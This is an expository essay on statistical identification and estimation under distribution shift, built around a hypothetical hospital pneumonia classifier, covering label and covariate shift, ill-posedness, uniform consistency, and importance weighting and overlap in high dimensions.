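# Identification and Estimation under Distribution Shift in High-Dimensional Data

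## Distribution shift and what it means to identify a quantity

Distribution shift occurs when a statistical model is applied to data from a different probability distribution than its training data. The usual accuracy guarantees in learning theory assume that all the data are independent draws from a single distribution. This assumption often fails once a model is in use, for example because a hospital buys new scanners or a disease becomes more or less common. Labels for the new data tend to be slow or expensive to get, so researchers study *unsupervised domain adaptation*, in which the analyst has labeled examples from the old distribution (the *source*, written p) but only unlabeled inputs from the new one (the *target*, written q).

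What the analyst can learn about the target depends on what stayed the same. A quantity is *identified* if the assumptions, together with unlimited data, leave only one possible value for it. *Estimation* means getting close to that value with the data and computers available. Identification does not guarantee that this is possible.

### A pneumonia classifier in an outbreak

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical hospital that trains a classifier f in August on the previous year's chest X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 0.1 percent of the training cases. For several months f flags about 0.1 percent of new patients, but in one week in January it flags 5 percent.

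The classifier has not changed, so the images must have, but we can infer little else from the 5 percent. A classifier trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to label doubtful cases "healthy", so the true share of sick patients may well be above 5 percent, as Lipton and colleagues suspected. But it could also be far below. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that a change in how the images look can affect a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is. If the hospital installed a new scanner over Christmas, for example, there may be no outbreak.

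Each image x has a label y, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. The hospital has pairs (x, y) from p but only images from q. With unlimited data it would know p(x, y) and q(x) exactly, but it would still have no target labels. It first wants to know q(y=1), the share of January patients who have pneumonia, and then it wants a classifier that works in January.

### Two ways to factor one distribution

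Any joint distribution of images and labels splits into a product in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Each factorization suggests an assumption about the shift: let the first factor change and hold the second one still.

*Covariate shift* is the assumption that q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). "Covariate" is the statistical term for an input. The mix of images arriving at the hospital has changed, but the probability of pneumonia given any particular image is the same as in August.

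*Label shift* is the assumption that q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). For example, the proportion of sick patients may change while the X-rays within each group, sick or healthy, look the same as before. In medicine this is often called *prevalence shift*.

These describe different events, though they can sound alike, and a small calculation shows how much they can differ. Lipton and colleagues suggest considering a classifier whose only input is whether the patient has a cough. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in August 80 percent of pneumonia patients and 5 percent of everyone else cough, and that the share of all patients who cough rises from about 5.1 percent in August to 8.75 percent in January.

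| | August | January, under label shift | January, under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 5.1% | 8.75% | 8.75% |
| Pneumonia patients who cough | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Coughing patients who have pneumonia | 1.6% | 46% | 1.6% |
| Patients who have pneumonia | 0.1% | 5% | 0.16% |

The hospital's data are the same in both January columns, but one assumption implies an outbreak at fifty times the normal level and the other implies a slight uptick. The cough data cannot show which assumption is right, so the choice must be based on knowledge of how the data arise.

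The most influential advice on making that choice is causal. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. If inputs cause labels, the mechanism is p(y|x), and covariate shift is the natural assumption. Their example is predicting splicing patterns from genomic sequences, since the cell's splicing machinery may work similarly in two species whose sequences differ a good deal. If labels cause inputs, the mechanism is p(x|y), which leads to label shift. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, a person intends to write a 7 and then produces the image, so the label causes the input.

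For medical images, the causal direction depends on where the labels came from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing could change a radiologist's visual reading, so in that case the image causes the label. It would not change a laboratory result, so there the disease causes the image. The direction is less clear for labels extracted from radiology reports, because the radiologist may also have known the patient's blood test results.

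In the running example, the plausibility of label shift depends on what y means. Lipton and colleagues defend label shift on the ground that diseases cause symptoms, but their label records whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If the physician diagnosed it by looking at the X-ray, the image is the cause under the editing test, and covariate shift becomes the better default. Label shift is plausible only if y stands for the disease itself, for example as confirmed by a laboratory test, so the example uses y in that sense from here on.

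### Identification, and how it fails

The standard definition of identification comes from the causal inference literature. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, take it from Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, and it carries over to distribution shift with little change. Call a complete specification of p(x, y) and q(x, y) a *world*, W. Let O(W) be the part of it that unlimited data would reveal, here p(x, y) and q(x), and let Q(W) be the quantity of interest, for instance q(y=1). Then Q is identified under a set of assumptions if, for any two worlds W₁ and W₂ that both satisfy them,

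O(W₁) = O(W₂) implies Q(W₁) = Q(W₂).

A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all worlds that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data. The definition does not involve sample size or any method of computation. Identification is a property of a particular quantity under particular assumptions, not of a dataset. For example, the share of January patients whom f flags is identified without any assumptions, because it depends only on q(x).

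In the cough example, under label shift, the share π of patients with pneumonia must satisfy 0.0875 = 0.8π + 0.05(1 − π). The only solution is π = 0.05, so label shift identifies π. The confusion-matrix estimator for label shift solves the same kind of equation, with a classifier's predictions in place of coughs. If coughs were equally common among patients with and without pneumonia, every value of π would fit equally well, so π would not be identified even though label shift still held.

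A quantity is not identified if it takes different values in two worlds that produce the same observable data. Suppose the hospital assumes nothing about January. In the first world, some rule g assigns each January image its true label, and 5 percent of patients have pneumonia. In the second, the images are the same but the true labels are 1 − g(x), so 95 percent have pneumonia. Both worlds share the same source data and the same q(x), so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them. A classifier with error e in the first world has error 1 − e in the second, so its error is at least 50 percent in one of them. Most people would rightly dismiss the second world as absurd, but doing so requires an assumption about how January resembles August.

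Covariate shift is one such assumption. It rules out the second world wherever the source has images, because there the hospital knows p(y|x) and the target must share it. Where the target has images of a kind that the source never produced, both worlds remain possible. Identification results for covariate shift therefore also require *overlap*, meaning that whatever occurs in the target must also occur in the source. This condition is easy to forget. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier that trains on photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The labeling rule may still hold, since a cartoon cat is a cat, but the photographs contain no labeled cartoons from which to learn it.

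*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) extends this kind of argument to every possible learning algorithm. It considers three assumptions. The first is covariate shift. The second is that p(x) and q(x) are close, meaning that they give similar probability to every region where two classifiers from a chosen class H disagree. The third is that some single classifier in H has low error on both source and target. The paper proves that covariate shift is not enough for learning when combined with only one of the other two. In each case it constructs source and target input distributions such that, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labeling of the target satisfies both assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least one half, with probability at least one half. The proof is the two-worlds argument on a fine grid. Source inputs sit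 on the odd points and target inputs on the even points, so the two distributions have no point in common, but simple classifiers can barely tell them apart. Two labeling rules agree on the odd points and disagree on all the even ones. Covariate shift holds under both, and whatever the algorithm outputs, its target errors under the two rules add up to 1. By an earlier result, closeness and a good joint classifier are sufficient together, so assuming covariate shift as well is unnecessary.

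These constructions violate overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out, in discussing their grid examples, that the phenomenon remains if the missing points have a very small probability in the source. Covariate shift then identifies the target labels, since unlimited source data would eventually include every point. But for any sample size fixed in advance, that probability can be small enough that the sample is likely to miss those points. The theorems therefore also cover cases where the target labels are identified but a learner cannot count on finding them.

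(A recent response is to let the learner decline. In *testable learning*, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the learner must either produce a predictor with low target error or reject the target sample.)

### From a unique answer to a number

A real hospital does not know p(x, y) or q(x). It has only some thousands of X-rays, so it needs an *estimator*, a rule for computing an approximate value of the quantity from a finite sample. An estimator is *consistent* if its error goes to zero as the sample grows. This is a weak requirement, since it does not limit how large the sample must be before the error is tolerable. Identification also does not guarantee stability. Maclaren and Nicholson stress that a unique answer can still change greatly when the data distribution changes very slightly.

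A classifier is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives match the actual frequencies. For example, of the images to which it gives a 30 percent chance of pneumonia, 30 percent show pneumonia. A classifier that is calibrated in the source may not be calibrated after a shift. In the cough example, a calibrated August model gives a coughing patient a 1.6 percent chance of pneumonia, but under label shift the chance in January is 46 percent. A *black-box predictor* is a trained classifier that the analyst uses only through its outputs, without assuming anything about how it works inside.

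Black boxes are attractive because the inputs have so many dimensions. Each pixel of an image is a separate variable, so a grayscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 dimensions. One second of speech at a common sampling rate has 16,000. If the hospital estimated p(x) with a histogram that recorded only whether each pixel is dark or light, it would need 2 to the power of 50,176 cells, and nearly all of them would be empty however many patients it examined. Smoother methods of density estimation do better but still struggle at this scale. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) treats the joint distribution of the pixels in photographs as too hard even to approximate. To produce a measurable covariate shift, it instead merges cats and dogs into one class, "animal", and varies the ratio of cats to dogs within it.

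The obvious way to use an identification proof is to estimate each distribution in its formula and do the algebra. This takes only a handful of percentages in the cough example, but for X-rays it requires estimating p(x|y) or the ratio q(x)/p(x) over all possible images. Lipton and colleagues observed in 2018 that previous methods for label shift needed such estimates and often got them with kernel methods, which compare data points pair by pair, scale poorly with dataset size, and do badly on high-dimensional data.

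### Lipton's obstacles

In August 2022 Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a talk on distribution shifts with a known causal structure at a workshop in Atlanta. The slides are in the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). One slide lists three obstacles to practicality.

The first is the gap between proving that a quantity is identified and having a way to estimate it. Lipton wrote that identification is nice, "but we need practical estimators for high-dim data". Much of the talk then presented estimators that his group had built for label shift and some related problems, but each one took separate work beyond the identification proof.

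A correct causal graph does not guarantee identification, because overlap can still fail. Suppose the hospital is right that disease causes the image and that each disease looks as it did in August. If the outbreak brings a disease absent from the August data, the source data contain no examples of what it looks like. The same problem arises under covariate shift when the new patients' images resemble nothing in the archive.

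The last obstacle is that the assumptions are too rigid, with "performance under fuzzy violations unknown". An outbreak seldom changes only the number of sick people. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, note that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the rate of positive cases changed along with treatment, the ages of the infected and the genetic makeup of the virus. Any of these could plausibly alter what an infected patient's X-ray looks like. So in a real January, p(x|y) is at best close to its August value, but the proof that label shift identifies q(y) requires the two to be equal.

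## Why an identified quantity may not be estimable

In the cough example, label shift identifies the share of patients with pneumonia as long as sick and healthy patients cough at different rates. The size of the difference is irrelevant to the proof, but it matters a great deal to the hospital. Suppose the hospital knows both rates exactly and estimates c, the share of January patients who cough, from a sample. It then solves for the share π who are sick:

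π = (c − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

Dividing by 0.75 makes any error in c a third larger. If 5 percent of patients have pneumonia, a sample of about 1,400 gives an estimate of π with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of one percentage point. If only 6 percent of pneumonia patients coughed, against 5 percent of everyone else, the equation would still have exactly one solution, but the hospital would have to divide by 0.01. That would multiply any error in c by 100, and the hospital would need about 4.8 million patients for the same precision.

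### Hadamard's three conditions

This kind of instability is an old topic in the study of *inverse problems*, where one observes an effect and has to work out the cause. The usual starting point is a set of conditions from the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard (1902). A problem is *well-posed* if

1. a solution exists for all admissible data,
2. the solution is unique, and
3. the solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

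A problem that fails any of these conditions is *ill-posed*. Maclaren and Nicholson argue that identification is only the uniqueness condition, and that a quantity is estimable only if all three hold.

Their argument starts from what identification does provide. Recall that O(W) is the data distribution that a world W produces, and Q(W) is the quantity of interest. If Q is identified, there is a function T from data distributions to answers with

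T(O(W)) = Q(W) for every allowed world W.

Maclaren and Nicholson prove that such a T exists exactly when Q is identified. T is *Fisher-consistent*, meaning that it gives the right answer at the true distribution. But in practice we have only a sample that approximates the true distribution, and the theorem does not establish how T behaves at distributions near the true one. The proof also does not construct T, because it uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain functions exist without providing a way to find them.

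Existence is usually the easiest condition to restore. If only 4 percent of the January sample happens to cough, the formula gives a pneumonia share of −1.3 percent, so no allowed world fits the sample exactly. The hospital can report zero, the nearest possible share, but instability has no such simple fix.

Maclaren and Nicholson illustrate instability with a variable y that is uniform between 0 and 1. Its cumulative distribution, the probability of a value of at most y, is F(y) = y, and its density is 1 everywhere. Now add a small ripple:

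F(y) = y + δ sin(y/δ), which has density 1 + cos(y/δ).

Here δ is 1 divided by a multiple of 2π, so that the ripple vanishes at both ends. The cumulative distribution has moved by at most δ, but the density now swings between 0 and 2, however small δ is. Each cumulative distribution has only one density, so the density is identified, but T is discontinuous. A finite sample determines F only approximately, so it cannot by itself distinguish a flat density from a rapidly oscillating one. This matters for distribution shift because the formulas in identification proofs contain many densities, such as p(x|y) and q(x). Similar equations arise when proxies stand in for a hidden variable or when an analyst tries to remove measurement error. For measurement error, Zinde-Walsh (2009) also found in *Errors-in-variables models* that the map from data to answer can be discontinuous.

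With finitely many unknowns and linear equations, as in the cough example, T is always continuous if the solution is unique. The problem can still be *ill-conditioned*, however. The *condition number* of a system of linear equations is the largest factor by which solving it can multiply a relative error in the data. A problem with a condition number of a billion is formally well-posed but of little use. Maclaren and Nicholson therefore allow that a badly conditioned quantity may not be estimable either, which makes estimability partly a matter of degree.

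### A mean that no sample can pin down

The mean is the classic example of an identified quantity that cannot be estimated without further assumptions. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) studies this example. The mean is trivially identified, since a distribution has only one, and the sample average is consistent for it by the law of large numbers.

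For any distribution F with mean zero and any sample size n, we can build a second distribution G that follows F with probability 1 − 1/n² and otherwise takes the value n³. The mean of G is n³ × 1/n² = n. But each draw has a 1/n² chance of being this added point, so a sample of n draws includes it with probability at most 1/n. For n = 1,000, the added point is at one billion and has a probability of one in a million. It raises the mean by 1,000, but at least 99.9 percent of samples do not contain it.

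When the point is missing, the sample looks just as it would under F. Any estimate is then off by at least n/2 under one of the two distributions. A larger sample does not help because the construction depends on the sample size. As n grows, F and G become harder to distinguish and their means move further apart.

Confidence intervals fail in the same way. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short argument, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose a rule turns any 100 observations into a finite interval for the mean. We can construct a distribution that is almost always 0, with a rare other value, so that 100 draws are all zeros with probability 0.99. The rare value can be as large as we like, so we can make it large enough that the mean falls outside the interval the rule gives for 100 zeros. The rule then misses the mean at least 99 percent of the time. *Theoretical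 Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the modern version of the theorem, which states that an interval valid for every distribution with a finite mean must have infinite expected length.

Estimating such a quantity requires stronger assumptions. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual options, including a known upper bound, a known variance and a condition on the tails. Many quantities in this subject are bounded by definition. The share of patients with pneumonia, for example, lies between 0 and 1, so if the hospital could label 1,000 random January patients, the standard error would be at most 1.6 percentage points whatever the true share.

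So the theorem doesn't prevent the hospital from estimating a class share or an error rate from labeled target data. Without target labels, the hospital has to use a formula that may divide by a number close to zero. Maclaren and Nicholson mention a parallel in economics, where the average effect of a treatment is unstable unless everyone's chance of receiving it stays at least a fixed distance from zero and one. Importance weights raise the same concern because they divide by source probabilities.

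Sometimes it is better to estimate a different quantity. The median, for instance, barely changes when a tiny amount of probability moves to a distant point, at least if the median is unique. Other quantities can be bounded on only one side. Maclaren and Nicholson cite a 1988 result by David Donoho that data can give a lower bound on the number of peaks in a density, but never an upper bound.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

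The sample mean is consistent only in the weaker of two senses. Write Tₙ for an estimate from n observations. It is *pointwise consistent* if, for every allowed world W and every tolerance ε > 0,

Pr(|Tₙ − Q(W)| > ε) → 0 as n grows.

It is *uniformly consistent* if the largest of these probabilities over all allowed worlds also goes to zero. Under pointwise consistency, the sample size needed for a given accuracy may depend on W, which the analyst does not know. With uniform consistency, one sample size works for every allowed world.

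In the cough example, the estimate of π is pointwise consistent whenever the two cough rates differ. It is not uniformly consistent over all such worlds, because the difference can be arbitrarily small. If the hospital assumes a difference of at least, say, ten percentage points, the estimate is uniformly consistent over the worlds that satisfy this assumption.

For a single numerical variable, the sample's cumulative distribution function converges to the true one at a guaranteed rate that does not depend on the true distribution. If T is also uniformly continuous, meaning that the same bound applies everywhere to how much a small change in this function can alter T, then applying T to the sample gives a uniformly consistent estimator.

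*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) contains the best-known negative result of this type in causal inference. The result concerns procedures that infer which variables cause which from observational data, even when some common causes are unobserved. Two of the paper's four authors, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, had helped develop those procedures.

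In one of its examples, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all their common causes, which nobody observes. All three have mean 0 and variance 1, and

X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The effect of smoking is b, but the correlation in the data is b + ac. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the correlation is exactly zero even though smoking has a large effect. The procedures exclude such coincidences with an assumption called *faithfulness*: when two variables are independent, the reason is the structure of the causal graph and not effects that happen to cancel. This seems mild, since exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients come from any smooth distribution. Under faithfulness, a correlation of zero identifies the effect of smoking as zero. (If the correlation is not zero, the procedure returns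 "no conclusion".)

But faithfulness still allows b = 0.7201. The correlation is then 0.0001, about a tenth of its sampling error in a sample of a million people. Robins and colleagues prove that for any sample size, some faithful distribution with a large causal effect is practically indistinguishable from one with no effect. Tests and estimators can be pointwise consistent here, but not uniformly consistent. The same is true when no common causes are hidden but the time order of the variables is unknown.

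Uniformly consistent estimators exist if the time order is known, the analyst observes every common cause, and the common causes take only finitely many values. If the common causes are continuous or take very many values, no such estimators exist unless one assumes some smoothness. I expect this limitation to matter most for high-dimensional data, since an X-ray, for example, has an enormous number of possible values.

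The seriousness of this problem depends on how much weight one gives to the worst case. As the sample grows, the troublesome distributions must lie ever closer to exact cancellation, so a Bayesian with a fixed, smooth prior gives them less and less probability. Robins and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the Bayesian test reaches no decision if the analyst's prior probability that there is no hidden common cause is very small relative to the sample size. The data cannot determine which prior is appropriate.

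Later work recovered uniform consistency by ruling out near-cancellation as well as exact cancellation. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang, 2012) showed that standard algorithms, some with modifications, are uniformly consistent under strengthened versions of faithfulness. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes, 2021) used a weaker assumption and an algorithm that can return "can't tell". These assumptions are harder to defend than plain faithfulness, because it is easier to believe that two effects do not cancel exactly than that they never come close.

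### From a proof to a usable tool

An identification proof is therefore only the first of several things a practitioner needs. The table lists these requirements and the kind of failure associated with each.

| Step | What it requires | A typical failure under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | No two allowed worlds produce the same data but different answers | The target contains a class that the source lacks, and no further assumption makes up for it |
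| Consistent at each fixed distribution | In each allowed world, the error goes to zero as data grow | The method relies on something that stays wrong however much data there is, such as a miscalibrated classifier |
| Uniformly consistent | The error goes to zero at one speed in all allowed worlds | Very different class shares can produce almost the same mixture of inputs |
| Accurate at realistic sample sizes | The error is tolerable with the data at hand | The classifier confuses two classes so often that correcting for its mistakes mostly amplifies noise |
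| Computable with trainable models | Someone can carry out the procedure on images or speech | The formula contains a density or an integral equation that current models approximate badly |

Even uniform consistency may be of little use in practice, because the uniform rate of convergence can be very slow. Suppose an analyst estimates a function of d variables and assumes only a limit on how steep it is. By a standard result in nonparametric statistics, halving the worst-case error takes about 2^(d+2) times as much data. That is a factor of 8 for one variable and 4,096 for ten. For an X-ray with 50,176 pixels, the factor is too large for any real dataset. This makes black-box predictors appealing, since they reduce each image to a few numbers.

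Economists have more precise terms for these intermediate cases. Escanciano (2016), in *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information*, calls a quantity *irregularly identified* if it is identified but its Fisher information is zero. Fisher information measures how sharply the data distribution responds to a change in the quantity. No well-behaved estimator of an irregularly identified quantity can attain the usual rate, at which four times the data halves the error. Fisher information is also zero when the quantity is not identified at all, so we cannot tell from a value of zero whether estimation is slow or impossible.

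Andrews and Mikusheva (2022), in *GMM is Inadmissible Under Weak Identification*, give some evidence of how often identification nearly fails in published work. They studied 121 analyses from the *American Economic Review* that used instrumental variables, a method that estimates a causal effect from outside influences on the supposed cause. In 56 of them, a standard measure of those influences' strength was below 10, which is usually taken as a warning sign.

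The paper's main theorem concerns the generalized method of moments, a common technique that picks the parameter values that bring certain averages closest to zero. When two distant values fit almost equally well, a tiny change in the data can make the estimate jump from one to the other. Andrews and Mikusheva prove that, for a broad class of error measures, any estimator with such jumps is dominated when identification is weak, meaning that some other estimator does at least as well in every case and better in some. The proof does not construct the better estimator, but in simulations based on the published analyses, averaging the estimate over many random resamples of the data smoothed out the jumps and typically reduced the error when the target quantity was bounded.

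### Are identification and estimation separate jobs?

Much of the causal inference literature treats identification and estimation as separate jobs. Maclaren and Nicholson describe the resulting workflow as finding out what can be estimated in principle and then calling up the statistics department. The reasoning behind it goes roughly as follows:

1. Data alone cannot answer a causal question or a question about an unlabeled target. The answer also depends on assumptions, for example about what stayed the same.
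2. Whether those assumptions determine the answer is a matter of logic. One can settle it by treating the data distribution as known, often from a causal graph alone, without specifying the functions that connect the variables.
3. A large enough sample reveals the data distribution as precisely as anyone could want.
4. So any identified quantity can be estimated, and what remains is to find an efficient estimator.

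Pearl and Bareinboim say their definition of identification captures the requirement that a quantity be "estimable from the data". A later survey, *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024), similarly describes one type of identifiability as whether a quantity such as a treatment effect "can be estimated".

Maclaren and Nicholson object to the step from 3 to 4. A close approximation to the data distribution gives a close approximation to the answer only if T is continuous, which depends on the functions that premise 2 leaves unspecified. In the density example, limiting how steeply the density can rise or fall rules out the rapid ripples and restores stability. More generally, a classical theorem guarantees that T is continuous if the map from worlds to data is continuous and one-to-one and the set of allowed worlds is *compact*. For sets of functions, compactness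 usually involves a limit on how fast the functions can vary.

*Regularization* puts this into practice by restricting the solution to such a set and loosening the restriction as data accumulate. But if the true density oscillates, a heavily regularized estimate will be wrong even though it is stable. On this view, a causal graph cannot show by itself which questions can be answered, because that depends on restrictions that do not appear in the graph.

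A defender of separating identification from estimation can reply that identification is still necessary, since without it no estimator can be consistent under every distribution the assumptions allow. Identification analysis also shows which assumptions the answer rests on, which a stable estimate can easily hide. Suppose the hospital's new scanner produces images unlike any in its archive. A smooth model will still give steady, repeatable predictions for them, but those predictions come from the model's assumed form and have no support in the archive.

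I think this reply justifies doing the identification analysis first, but it does not justify step 4. The conditions in an identification proof usually have to be tightened before they are useful for estimation, and whoever tightens them has to know what the proof relies on. In the cough example, "the two rates differ" has to become "the two rates differ by at least ten points", which the hospital can check in its labeled August data. In the smoking example, the corresponding condition is that the hidden common causes do not almost cancel the effect of smoking, and nobody can check that without measuring those causes.

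## Covariate shift: overlap and importance weights in many dimensions

The hospital wants to know how accurate its classifier is on January's images, as well as the share of sick patients. To fit covariate shift, let y in this section be a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, so p(y|x) is the probability that a radiologist finds pneumonia in image x.

### Reweighting the source

Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss of a classifier h on one example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of h is its expected loss. Under covariate shift, the target risk is

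R_q(h) = Σ_y ∫ q(x) p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) dx

= Σ_y ∫ p(x) p(y|x) [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(h(x), y) dx

= E_p[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The first line uses the assumption that p(y|x) is the same in both populations, and the second multiplies and divides by p(x). The last line is an average over the source, where the hospital has labels, so the target risk is identified. The ratio w(x) is the *importance weight* of x. If one kind of image makes up 2 percent of the August data and 6 percent of the January data, each mistake on it counts three times. To estimate the target risk, the hospital averages the weighted losses over labeled August images that it did not use to train h.

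The division requires overlap, which means that p(x) must be positive wherever q(x) is. Suppose 10 percent of January's images are of a kind that never occurred in August. The weighted average then converges to the contribution of the other 90 percent. The classifier could be right on all of the new images or wrong on all of them, so the data only narrow its January error rate to a range ten percentage points wide. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) surveys methods for this situation, including bounds that become informative if one assumes a limit on how steeply the average outcome can change between similar inputs.

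### A small shift in every coordinate

Overlap is enough for identification, but the weights can still be too uneven to use. Suppose the inputs have d independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution in the source. In the target, every coordinate has mean 0.1 instead of 0. The weight is then

w(x) = exp(0.1(x₁ + … + x_d) − 0.005d).

Overlap holds everywhere, and we know the weights exactly. They average 1 in the source, as importance weights always do under overlap. For a single coordinate the expected squared weight is exp(0.01), and because the coordinates are independent, the expected squares multiply:

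E_p[w(x)²] = exp(0.01d).

This number determines the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the n weighted ones. It is roughly n / E_p[w²] if the loss is unrelated to the weights. Analysts usually compute it from a sample as (Σw)² / Σw².

| Coordinates | Best possible accuracy at telling source from target | Effective share of the data | exp(KL divergence) |
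|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 99% | 1.005 |
| 100 | 69% | 37% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.005% | 148 |
| 50,176 | almost 100% | about 10⁻²¹⁸ | about 10¹⁰⁹ |

The shift in a single coordinate is barely noticeable, but with 1,000 coordinates, a million labeled examples have an effective sample size of about 45 after importance weighting. With as many coordinates as the X-ray has pixels, no dataset anyone could collect would be large enough.

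Real pixels are not independent, which can make the problem milder or worse. If the new images are just brighter overall, the shift is nearly one-dimensional. But a new scanner may also add a faint noise pattern that was very rare in the old images, and that alone can make the weights extreme. Chen and colleagues describe the same growth for sequences, where the weight is a product over time steps. If the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, the expected squared weight after T steps is the one-step value raised to the power T.

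### Two measures of the sample size

The effective sample size is based on variance, which can greatly overstate how much data weighting requires. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, looked at the typical size of the error instead. Their result uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the source,

L = E_q[log w(x)],

which is the average log weight of a target point. They prove that a sample of roughly exp(L) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, as long as log w(x) is close to L for most target points. More precisely, with n = exp(L + t) the expected absolute error is at most

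‖f‖ (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_q(log w(x) > L + t/2)),

where f is the function to average, here the loss, and ‖f‖ is its root mean square in the target. With only exp(L − t) points, the estimate fails even for the constant function 1. The weights should average 1, but in most samples their average is too small.

In the Gaussian example, L = 0.005d, which is half the exponent of the expected squared weight. At d = 1,000, e^L is about 148, while the expected squared weight is about 22,000. Rare points cause the difference. The expected squared weight in the source equals the expected weight in the target, E_p[w²] = E_q[w], and a few enormous weights can dominate this average while hardly affecting the average log weight. A typical target point has a weight of about 148, but half of the expected squared weight comes from points with weights above 3.3 million, which make up less than 0.1 percent of the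 target. Leaving them out would change the target average of a loss between 0 and 1 by less than 0.001.

This is the reasoning behind *truncation*, where the analyst caps or discards the largest weights and accepts some bias. In the example, discarding points with weights above 22,000 would reduce the expected squared weight from 22,000 to about 1,250, but would ignore 6 percent of the target.

The figure of 148 is only a rough guide. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorems of Chatterjee and Diaconis are more precise than the threshold in their abstract. The theorems also depend on how much the log weight varies. At d = 1,000 its standard deviation is about 3.2, so the sample size needed could easily differ from 148 by a factor of 20 or more. The threshold becomes relatively sharper as d grows, because L grows in proportion to d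 and the standard deviation only in proportion to √d. By either measure, however, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

The hospital also can't rely on its own sample to detect the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the source is uniform over N points and the target puts just over half of its probability on one of them. Every other point has weight 1/2. Until the sample includes the special point, all its weights are equal, so the estimated variance is zero and the computed effective sample size is n, even though the sample is missing half of the target. The average weight would expose the problem, since it is 1/2 instead of 1, but in many applications the weights are known only up to a constant factor. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking instead that the largest weight is on average a small share of the total, say 1 percent,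 but they use this example to show that this check can also fail.

### What strict overlap rules out

A common way to exclude extreme weights is to assume *strict overlap*. Pool equal numbers of source and target inputs, and let e(x) be the probability that an input x came from the target. Strict overlap means that, for some fixed η > 0,

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for every x.

With η = 0.1, all weights lie between 1/9 and 9. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) showed that this condition severely limits how much the two populations can differ as a whole, even though it seems mild for each input separately. The paper compares treated and untreated patients instead of a source and a target, but the mathematics is the same.

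If η = 0.1, no classifier can distinguish source from target with more than 90 percent accuracy, and the KL divergence between the two populations is at most 1.76, however many variables there are. The divergence is a sum with one term per variable, and each term measures the information that variable adds to the previous ones. With 1,000 variables, the average term is therefore at most 0.00176.

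D'Amour and colleagues also bound the difference in means. For η = 0.1, the distance between the two mean vectors is at most 2.67 times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix (the variance along the direction in which the inputs vary most). If the variables are independent with variance 1, the average difference per variable is therefore at most 2.67/√d. This is 0.27 for 100 variables, 0.084 for 1,000 and 0.012 for 50,176, so a shift of 0.1 in each of 1,000 variables exceeds the bound. Estimating the target risk requires only an upper limit on the weights, but relying on that limit alone only raises the constant from 2.67 to 2.83.

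If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, as they may in images, the largest eigenvalue grows with d, so the bound on the means need not shrink. The limits on accuracy and KL divergence still apply.

With normally distributed inputs, strict overlap fails after any shift because the weights are unbounded. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work avoids this problem by assuming that the density ratio is either bounded or exactly known.

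Overlap also conflicts with the other assumption that identification requires. In causal inference, adjusting for more variables makes it more plausible that the analyst has measured every common cause, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents this as a basic difficulty of observational studies. Covariate shift involves a similar trade-off. Radiologists may read images from different scanners differently, so the hospital might add the scanner model to x to make p(y|x) more likely to be stable. But if the new scanner arrived in January, every patient scanned on it is certain to be a January patient, and overlap fails for all of them.

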